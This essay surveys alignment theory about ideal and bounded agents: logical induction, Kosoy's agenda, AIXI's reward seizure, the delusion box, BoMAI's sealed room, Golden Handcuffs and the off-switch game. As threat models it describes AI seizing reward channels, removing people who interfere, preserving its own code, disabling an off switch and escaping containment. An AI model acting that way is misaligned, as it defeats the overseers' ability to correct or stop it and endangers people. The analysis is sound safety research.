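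### What the relaxation argument proves

Soares and Sotala can both be right, because Soares is talking about whether a solution exists and Sotala about whether people will find a useful one. Let $B$ be the set of programs that solve a problem within real limits, and let $U$ be the set of programs that solve it with unlimited computation. A program that works on a small computer also works on a large one, so

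$$B \subseteq U.$$

Problem relaxation proves only that if nobody knows a program in $U$, then nobody knows one in $B$. It does not show which programs in $U$ resemble a program in $B$, or which ones researchers will think of first.

The argument also fails when other parts of the problem gain unlimited computation, as it did for the gate that checks updates. Sennesh gives the example of two agents with unlimited resources, which cannot fully reason about each other. An agent can leave its own computing power unused, but it cannot make its rival do the same.

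Maxwell and Wentworth discussed a different mistake, treating the failure of one ideal algorithm as proof that a problem is hard. Maxwell's example was the worry that Solomonoff induction could assign high probability to hypotheses designed to mislead. As Wentworth replied, people can use another method.

A fault in AIXI shows that AIXI is not in $U$, but $U$ may still contain many other programs. AIXI's tendency to tamper with its instruments therefore rules out only one program, and the case for calling the diamond problem hard rests on Soares's claim that nobody knows any program that would solve it.

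Researchers who find a program in $U$ still have to get from it to a practical one. Hobson, who commented on Wentworth's essay, expects this to go well because he thinks most efficient and comprehensible algorithms tend towards some neat ideal as their resources grow. Chess fits this description, but many practical algorithms can tend towards the same ideal. A chess program that counts pieces and one that judges positions with a neural network would both play perfectly if they could search to the end of the game, so a programmer who knows what perfect play is still doesn't know which one to write. The video game is a worse case, because the main idea behind the practical program is to avoid doing what the ideal one does.

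### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, assessed the research that MIRI called highly reliable agent design. MIRI was seeking a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside. Dewey thought the result might look like an improved AIXI.

In Dewey's summary, the argument for this research is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI is advanced enough, so even small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic, and designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many such mistakes. Dewey agreed that AIXI was unsatisfying and that the danger was real, but he gave only about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI, even if it reached maturity and hardly anyone worked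 on alternatives. Taking the alternatives into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

He mainly doubted whether the theory would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this evidence much too weak to support MIRI's argument. Describing a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method might be possible in theory, but it might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails. He also thought practical approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

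Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Cannell had made a cruder version of this point in 2015, reporting that a search of a large machine learning forum found a single mention of AIXI. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey saw a weakness in this evidence, because he knew that good work from MIRI could go unrecognised. He believed that its work on decision theory was good philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

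Dewey preferred instead to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to check with people when unsure. He drew on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to realise that they would not approve of being killed. If the AI's idea of what people want is roughly right, it will ask them what to do and refrain from manipulating them, and they can correct its remaining mistakes. Dewey admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose and that researchers had done little work on it.

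Soares (So8res) called Dewey's account a solid summary in a reply collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. He suggested that AIXI had influenced few people partly because it combines ideas they already used, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching ahead through possible moves. He would instead judge basic theory by the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also denied that MIRI expected every flaw to be catastrophic. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce an AI that did not work, and that another likely result was an AI so obviously misaligned that its developers would not use it.

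Dewey asked which failures the research was meant to prevent. Soares named several, including an AI whose objective matches the intended one at low capability but diverges from it at high capability, and an AI with a reason to mislead its programmers. But he said there was usually no simple link between one research problem and one failure. He expected a better general understanding of AI to help with many failures at once. That makes the research hard to judge, because being unable to prevent a particular failure would not count against it. Soares and Yudkowsky later came to feel that their past efforts on alignment had failed.

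Dewey still wanted some of this work done because a 10% chance of being very useful was enough for him, particularly since few other people would do it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Much of Dewey's criticism concerns theories that aim to be complete, whatever they assume about computation. A theory with realistic limits built in would answer Sotala's objection, but it could still fail Dewey's test if nobody could connect it to the systems that developers build.

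### Logical induction

Bounded rationality is the study of the best possible behaviour within limits. *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) lists limits on processing time, memory and knowledge. Logical induction covers one part of this subject, which is what to believe about mathematical facts before having time to work them out.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation that one has not yet done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then the statement that it is a 7 follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth of this sort does. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 +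 1 = 2. A person who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence $\varphi$ has a share that pays 1 dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.

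A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. A value or loss is possible if it is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems proved so far. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market. A strategy normally counts as efficiently computable if the trader's work on day $n$ takes at most some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^3$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this choice as not crucial to the definition.

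For example, suppose the reasoner keeps offering 30 cents for a share in "the $n$th digit of π is a 7", for larger and larger $n$. A trader can sell it one share, wait until the digit is known, and sell it the next. After 1,000 sales the trader has taken in 300 dollars and paid out about 100, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The trader's profit keeps growing, so the reasoner fails the criterion. To pass, the reasoner has to settle on prices near 10 cents for distant digits, provided that no efficient method predicts those digits better.

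The criterion also penalizes inconsistency. Suppose the reasoner assigns a probability of 70% to "this program outputs 0" and 70% to "this program outputs 1". A trader who knows that at most one can be true sells one share of each for $1.40 in total and pays out at most $1. If the reasoner makes the same mistake about infinitely many programs, the trader's profit has no limit. The reasoner therefore has to learn that the two outputs exclude each other, even when it has no time to run the programs.

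Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can satisfy the criterion, and that any reasoner that satisfies it becomes logically consistent in the limit. Such a reasoner also learns many patterns long before it could check the individual cases, and forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a weaker form of the trust that a self-improving AI would need to have in its successor, because the AI would also have to trust its successor's actions.

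The algorithm in "Logical Induction" is computable, but the paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It says that the algorithm wastes resources, does not choose what to think about, and has poor guarantees about how soon its beliefs become good. The theory requires the traders to be efficient but hardly limits the reasoner. It is still unbounded analysis in one respect, since it defines good reasoning without giving a usable method, but it assumes far less than AIXI does.

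### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), by Vanessa Kosoy of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, starts from AIXI and lists its lack of computational limits as the first problem to solve. Restricting AIXI to programs that run quickly, the obvious fix, typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but that would still take far too long.

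At the other extreme, efficient methods exist for worlds with few possible states, but the real world has too many. Even 300 light switches have more on-off combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an agent cannot treat each combination as a separate state. It has to describe the switches one by one and use the fact that most of them do not affect one another.

Kosoy is therefore looking for a "frugal" replacement for the Solomonoff prior. It should favour simple hypotheses and include some rich enough to describe the real world, but an agent should be able to find a good plan for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. Kosoy has a language for building large models out of parts. The time needed to find the best plan for a model in this language grows only polynomially with the length of the model's description. In a later review of the article, Kosoy says the general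 problem is still very much open.

#### Guarantees about learning

Kosoy also wants a stronger guarantee than AIXI offers. AIXI does well on average over all computable worlds, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the one people live in. Kosoy wants to limit an agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by having to learn which world it is in instead of knowing from the start.

No such limit exists if the agent can make irreversible mistakes. Suppose it has to choose between two doors. In one possible world, door A leads to a reward of −1 forever and door B to +1 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, there is a world in which it gets −1 forever, and unlimited computing power would not help.

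Ruling out such traps is not enough either. Suppose the agent gets a reward only after it enters a password of 20 binary digits, and it can try as often as it likes. The password takes only 20 bits to describe, but there are about a million possibilities, so the agent will need about half a million attempts on average. Limits on regret therefore have to depend on more than how simple the world is to describe.

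#### Worlds too complicated to model

A limited agent will often have no hypothesis that exactly describes its world, because the world is larger than the agent and may contain other agents that are modelling it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this difficulty, as Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In a simple version, the agent keeps a range of probabilities and chooses the plan with the best guaranteed result over that range.

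Suppose a stallholder knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Selling ice cream earns 100 pounds on a dry day and nothing in the rain, while selling sandwiches earns 60 pounds on a dry day and 50 in the rain. At a 60% chance of rain, ice cream earns 40 pounds on average and sandwiches 54. At 20%, ice cream earns 80 and sandwiches 58. The stallholder sells sandwiches, because they bring in at least 54 pounds on average wherever the true chance lies in the range. This guarantee doesn't require an exact model of the weather.

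#### Agents that choose what to compute

In another part of the agenda, an agent can run programs and learn from their outputs, much as it learns from its surroundings. It could use what it learns about computation to plan better and perhaps to improve how it learns. Kosoy contrasts these "metacognitive" agents with logical induction, which only forms beliefs, has no useful guarantee of speed, receives theorems in a fixed order, and does not use what it has learned to learn better.

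The two approaches have since come closer together. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (first author Appel, 2025) proves limits on regret for infra-Bayesian agents. The algorithm in the proof forms its beliefs in much the same way as a logical inductor and then acts on them.

#### Where the agenda stands

The eventual aim is to prove that a method of aligning AI works under clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a system is secure does not stop someone from using their birthday as a password. Engineers would still have to check that the assumptions hold.

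That aim is a long way off, and few people are working towards it. An undated funding proposal by Kosoy, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The proposal had raised nothing on the site where Kosoy posted it. It describes current work on metacognitive agents, situations with several agents, and how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of parts.

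Kosoy still uses unbounded analysis. The plan for the alignment method begins with a toy model that ignores limits on computation, or requires only that some computer could run it. Later versions add limits on memory and then on time, and each stage is meant to show which results still hold under the new limit. This addresses Sotala's worry better than arguing about whether unlimited computation is a good assumption, because a question that makes sense only for an unlimited agent should disappear as limits are added.

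### The programmer from the future

In the 2015 debate, Soares asked Cannell how a programmer from the future, who knows how to build a general AI, would explain the way it models the world at several levels. Soares expected to hear how to set up the system, what data to give it, and how it then builds up its descriptions of the world. He imagined the programmer walking him through the system's discovery of general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

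Cannell expected the AI to consist largely of neural networks but thought the programmer would know in some detail what their circuits were doing. Another commenter, apparently David Krueger, replied that researchers understood their methods of finding solutions fairly well but not the solutions themselves, which were what mattered for safety.

Trained models support part of each answer. A developer can explain how to set up a language model and train it on a great deal of data, much as Soares expected. The trained model can discuss a diamond as a gemstone, a crystal or an arrangement of carbon atoms, although nobody wrote rules to connect these descriptions. But the developer cannot give the kind of explanation Soares hoped for of how the model came to do this, so Krueger's reply still applies.

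The success of trained models shows that developers did not need to solve the problem of multi-level models in principle before building systems that handle it well in practice. Sotala was right to expect experimental work to make progress on it. That success also counts against an assumption behind some of the earlier theory. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) observes that MIRI's early work, including its work on Löb's theorem, assumed that people would write the first self-improving AI by hand in code they could understand.

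However, a model that can talk sensibly about diamonds may have no goal that refers to diamonds, and developers who wanted it to have one would have to train it in. They can reward answers and actions that look right to them, but an outcome can measure well without being good, and no amount of extra prediction changes that. Conjecture warns of the opposite mistake to the one Sotala described. Researchers who tie alignment too closely to present machine learning may solve a problem for systems with limited influence on the world and learn nothing about systems whose influence has no known limit.

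Trained models don't show that theory is unnecessary, either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that without a good theory of training, people are in effect building general AI by trial and error. Kosoy likewise argues that experiments alone cannot give much confidence about new scales and designs, although theory and experiment together might. Kosoy also thinks it's plausible that current neural networks already learn roughly the way a frugal prior would require. If so, a theory of bounded agents might one day explain why these networks work, which would meet Dewey's demand for an axiomatic theory that explains a real system.

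## What has been proved about ideal agents and their reward

The best-known prediction about AIXI is that it would seize its own reward channel, the physical or software route that carries the reward signal to it. Suppose its owners press a key whenever it does something useful. AIXI would do useful things as long as that was the best way to get them to press the key. Once it found a reliable way to control the key, it would do that instead. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) credits Yudkowsky with an early version of this argument.

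Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the reasoning step by step:

1. AIXI considers every computable account of its environment. If the world is computable, one of these accounts is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer.
2. This account is true, so it goes on predicting the rewards correctly while its rivals make mistakes. AIXI will probably come to believe it.
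3. If AIXI could take over the world, and stay in control by removing everyone able to interfere, it could have the maximum reward for the rest of its life.
4. AIXI searches every plan and picks the one with the highest expected reward, so if such a plan exists, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of these steps, and AIXI's full specification leaves little room for that. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so it would not miss the idea. The task does not appear in its formula, so it would have no loyalty to the task. The keyboard, the cable and the owners are all on the environment's side of the Cartesian boundary, so the boundary gives no grounds for an objection either.

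The argument still depends on conditions that may not hold. There may be no plan that succeeds, or AIXI may never learn enough to find one. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI may never behave optimally if it believes that exploring would lose it too much reward.

The argument also applies to agents much less idealised than AIXI. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes people using a reward button to train an AI to put an apricot on a plate. The AI could make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change what pressing it does, or take control of the reward signal itself.

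### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box, and the box applies that program to whatever comes back:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

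Here $o^e_t$ is what the world sends in cycle $t$, $d_t$ is the agent's program, and $o_t$ is what finally reaches the agent. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all built like AIXI but with different aims:

- The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, maximises reward. It sets the box to report the maximum reward in every cycle.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and every cycle of delay halves the score. It uses the box to produce those observations.
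- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to send something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, simple arithmetic shows when the box becomes attractive. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

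$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work uses the box once it is 67% sure it has one. An agent that expects 90% of the maximum waits until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower $P$. If it could reach its goal honestly in 10 steps, or fake the evidence with 3 observations, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

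Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn it. An agent that avoids the delusion box can still be unsafe, because an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to care what its experiments do to people.

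#### Agents that can die

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can already give itself the maximum reward, so its only risk is becoming a different agent. Ring and Orseau argue that its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They show this for a special case where the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, and where the agent can still observe the true state of the world while giving itself false rewards.

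The goal-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because faking its goal requires blocking out the world, which would leave it unable to see and avoid danger. It may first look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and use the box afterwards. This supports the third step of the argument about AIXI, that an agent that has seized its reward still has a reason to deal with anyone who might take it away.

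#### Defining the goal inside the agent's model

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers should define an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that wanted apricots, for example, would count the apricots in its model, and a faked signal would not change the count. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem. It acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but says an agent without one has simpler problems, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair. Designers would still face the difficulty that Soares found in the diamond-making program, because they would have to identify the apricots in a model that nobody wrote.

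### Would an advanced agent look for a way to tamper?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a box to tamper with. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what an agent would do if it learned its goal from what it observed. They find that such an agent can never distinguish the message from what the message is about.

Suppose a caretaker looks at a garden each evening and types a score from 0 to 10, which a robot gardener receives as its reward. The robot could conclude that its reward is either the state of the garden or the number that reaches its computer. Both hypotheses fit every evening so far, and no observation can refute the one about the number.

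Several assumptions take the argument from this ambiguity to a robot that seizes the keyboard.

**The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.** This has to include hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The usual objection is that reward is not what a trained system aims at. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so the robot might end up caring about neat hedges and never think about the score. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this among the topics of an interview, together with an analogy to evolution. (Evolution selected people for having children, yet people use contraception.)

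Cohen has replied that the assumption already covers how the environment produces rewards, because that is part of how the environment works, though he regrets not making this clearer. He adds that his argument depends only on how an agent behaves if it does well at getting reward, not on what it ultimately wants. This answers the objection for agents that would still get high reward in new situations, but whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

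**The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.** A strong enough bias would make the robot ignore the hypothesis about the number. But to build one in, the designers would have to express "the state of the garden" in terms that the robot's model can use, which brings back the problem with Hibbard's proposal.

**The agent takes the value of information into account, and testing the two hypotheses sacrifices little reward.** The robot could neglect the garden for a day and type a 10 itself. Suppose it gives the hypothesis about the number a probability of 1%, normally earns 7 points an evening, and has 1,000 evenings left. If the test works, it gains 3 points every evening, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 3,000 = 30 points. If the test fails, it loses one evening's reward, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 7, or about 7 points. The expected gain is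 larger, so the robot runs the test.

The result changes if the caretaker would scrap a robot caught at the keyboard. The robot would then risk nearly 7,000 points for an expected gain of 30, so it would leave the keyboard alone as long as it expected the caretaker to catch it.

**Some way to intervene exists, and the agent could beat the people who try to stop it.** Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that an AI with very restricted actions would have no way to intervene, but suggests that internet access would give an advanced AI many options. It compares a contest between such an AI and people to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. The comparison favours the AI, because people choose its hardware, connections and tasks before the contest starts, whereas in Go both sides see the whole board and neither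 can change the rules.

The result is therefore an argument from stated assumptions, several of them about what is likely, and not a proof about any trained system. Cohen and his co-authors nevertheless concluded from it, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

Cohen and colleagues also consider five ways to avoid the problem and explain their concerns about each. Three are imitating people instead of maximising reward, inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the better actions a person might take. The other two are myopia, or caring only about the near future, and risk aversion. Researchers have worked out a myopic design and a risk-averse design in enough detail to prove theorems about them.

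### BoMAI: caring only about the current episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, introduced a variant of AIXI called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and in each episode it chooses actions to maximize only the reward from that episode.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for any remaining steps. It therefore cannot affect the outside world until all the rewards it is designed to maximize have been fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them.

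A second person, the mentor, chooses BoMAI's actions for entire episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. The mentor steps in less often over time because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, for instance by proposing cancer research the mentor could not have thought of.

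#### Why a sealed room is not enough

The computer stores past rewards in memory, which can change. BoMAI might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. It could then persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that would eventually change the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief predicts every reward as well as the correct one does.

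Cohen and colleagues' solution is to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of memory during an episode. If the reward depends only on the room, a hypothesis can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens and simulate the missed time afterwards. If the reward depends on what BoMAI's actions cause outside, the hypothesis has to simulate the outside world during the episode too, which should take more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ = 1/10, ten extra units reduce the starting weight by a factor of ten billion.

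They call a hypothesis benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI causes during that episode. Their safety theorem is:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} \mathbb{P}\left[\,\exists\, i_0\ \ \forall\, i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\,\right] = 1$$

Here $i$ is the episode number and $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the hypothesis that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of the episode and uses for planning. With a heavy enough penalty, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses is as close to 1 as the designers like.

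In the proof, the true hypothesis needs a fixed amount of memory, and with a heavy enough penalty, hypotheses that need more will probably lose to it in the long run. Cohen and his co-authors assume that every harmful hypothesis accurate enough to survive needs more memory than the true one. So from some episode onwards, only benign hypotheses can win.

The theorem does not specify when that episode occurs, and until then BoMAI may plan with a harmful hypothesis. There is also little evidence for the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and found that successful neural networks were generally larger when the task had more variables. The smallest network had 8 units in its widest layer and the largest had 1,600. However, two versions of the same walking task both had 24 variables, and their networks had 400 and 1,600 units,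 so difficulty may matter as much as the number of variables. They present these results only as a sign that people can test the assumption.

#### What the room has to do

The safety theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room blocks every route by which information could escape. The proposed room blocks all known routes, but a designer can't check it against unknown ones, such as an undiscovered physical effect.

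The operator remembers BoMAI's answers after leaving the room, so the answers still affect the world. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can keep experimenting until something works. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can enter the room and ask for the best argument against the next answer.

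This may be too optimistic. BoMAI could offer the operator a get-rich scheme in return for the maximum reward. It would be indifferent to the scheme's effects on anyone outside, and the theorem does not rule out that the scheme will harm them as a side effect, even if BoMAI has no ambitions in the outside world.

### Golden Handcuffs: fear of an imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the open world and make the agent cautious instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent only has to consider −L possible and never receives it.

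The name comes from the employment benefits that make a well-paid person reluctant to leave a job. Suppose L is 99, the agent's usual work reliably earns 0.9, and a new scheme would earn 1 unless it led to a permanent loss. If the chance of the loss is $p$, the scheme is worth $1 - 100p$, so it beats the usual work only if $p$ is below 0.1%. The threshold is this low because the scheme can add only 0.1 to what the agent already earns, and the possible loss is far larger.

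The agent also has one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. At each step the agent works out its predicted value, the average future reward it expects from its best plan, with later rewards counting for less. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for that step. With L = 99, a scheme with a 2% chance of permanent loss that otherwise earns 1 is worth

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-99) = -1.00,$$

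so if this is the agent's best plan, the mentor takes over. At a 1% chance the scheme would be worth 0 and the agent would act for itself. In general the mentor takes over once the chance of permanent loss reaches $2/(L+1)$, or sooner if the other outcomes are worth less than 1.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of this at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, but each random turn lasts longer as time goes on. The mentors' share of the steps eventually shrinks to zero, though this can take a long time. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99, so that it looks ahead about 100 steps, random turns still take up about 70% of the steps around the millionth and about 4% around the trillionth.

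#### The capability theorem

Let $N_\epsilon(T)$ be the number of steps, out of the first $T$, at which the agent's expected future reward is at least $\epsilon$ below what the best mentor would get. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[N_\epsilon(T)\right]}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}} = 0.$$

The theorem requires that real rewards are never negative, that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and that the agent consults the mentor in question often enough. $T^{2/3}$ is 1% of the steps when $T$ is a million and 0.1% when it is a billion, so the agent comes to match or beat its mentors almost all the time.

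The guarantee takes effect very late, however. Ebtekar and Cohen also bound the sum of the squared shortfalls, and their bound includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. The sum can't exceed $T$, because no shortfall is larger than 1. With $L = 99$, this term alone is larger than $T$ until the agent has taken about 200 trillion steps, so the bound rules out nothing before then. An actual agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

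#### The safety theorem

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the agent drives a delivery van and no mentor has ever taken it onto a motorway. One of the agent's hypotheses is that everything works as usual until the van first enters a motorway, after which every reward is −L. Nothing in the van's history counts against this hypothesis. It is also short to state, so the Solomonoff prior gives it a fair amount of weight, which lowers the predicted value of entering a motorway.

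Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by considering programs that read the history and stop at exactly that moment. A short program can stop when the van first enters a motorway, so that moment is very new. Stopping on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon would take a long program containing a long number. They add up the weights $2^{-\ell}$ of all programs that stop at a given moment, where $\ell$ is a program's length in bits. If the total is at least $C/(L+1)$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower and a mentor acts. When the agent acts for itself, it chooses an action that keeps the total below this limit.

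A consequence is easier to apply. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. For some constant $C'$, if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C'},$$

then the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has caused it. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, as they would with a list of forbidden plans, because the theorem covers every simple event at once. The mentors don't have to recognise every catastrophe either. They only have to know something safe to do.

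This requires a very large L, because each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the L needed. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least $10^{30}$, and the capability bound then guarantees nothing until the agent has taken at least $10^{180}$ steps. The agent also becomes more timid as L rises. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether designers can find an acceptable balance.

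They name other limits too. Nobody can compute the agent exactly. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it cannot be the first to achieve something that no mentor could do. The guarantee depends on mentors never causing a catastrophe, even when they take over halfway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over the original may be unable to stop the successor.

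### Both designs under the omnipotence test

Neither pair of theorems covers an agent with unlimited knowledge and power, so the verdicts that follow are unproved inferences from the two designs' definitions. They come from removing the limits on knowledge and power separately, and then together.

Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would stay on task "even if it became omniscient". The definition supports them as long as the room prevents outside events from changing the current episode's rewards, because an omniscient agent would then know that it had nothing to gain from those events. It would also skip the early period in which BoMAI may have a harmful hypothesis.

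Unlimited power is different, because the room would no longer contain BoMAI. It would still care only about the current episode's reward, but it could act outside the room during the episode and would do whatever best secured that reward. It might stop the operator from pressing the button that ends the episode, or set the reward itself. An omnipotent BoMAI could give itself the maximum reward and would gain nothing from hurting anyone, but one that was very powerful without being omnipotent might hurt people to raise its chance of the maximum reward from 99% to 99.9%.

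Golden Handcuffs has the opposite weakness. If the agent gained a striking new power but no new knowledge, its first use of that power would be a new event. If that event was simple to describe and L was large enough, a mentor would take over and could shut the agent down, which counts as failing safely.

If the agent suddenly knew every fact, it would know that the reward of −L never comes. Its predicted value would never fall to −1, so the handcuffs would never take effect. Mentors would still take their random turns, but the rest of the time the agent would maximise reward like AIXI, and it would seize the reward channel if that gave the most reward. The safety theorem would still be true, but it would not cover this agent, because it assumes an agent that gives some weight to the loss.

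The omnipotence test and unbounded analysis therefore lead to different conclusions about Golden Handcuffs. The agent in the safety theorem already has unlimited computing power, but it stays cautious because it cannot compute what will follow an event that has never happened. The omnipotence test assumes the agent knows this, which removes its caution. Combining the two designs would not pass the full test either, because complete power would let the agent open the room and complete knowledge would still remove its caution.

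### Deference that runs out

Yudkowsky calls a similar difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Some researchers hope that an AI will accept correction if it is unsure what people want and believes they know better. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as a game about an off switch.

Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10 points to its owner, and that switching off is worth 0. The owner knows which is true and makes the right choice about the off switch 95% of the time. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 0 points. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 4.5 points, so it defers to its owner.

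The robot then watches its owner for a year and becomes 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 points, while leaving the switch alone is worth only 9.4 because the owner might press it by mistake, so the robot disables the switch. In this example, it stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure.

Supporters of such designs can defend this behaviour when the robot has correctly learned what its owner wants, since an owner who then switches it off by mistake loses by doing so. But the off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. If they gave the robot a faulty definition of "what the owner wants", it can learn everything that definition allows, become certain, and still be wrong. It will then treat the owner's attempts to stop it as errors. Designers could have the robot consider a wider range of definitions, but this helps only if a good one is among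 them.

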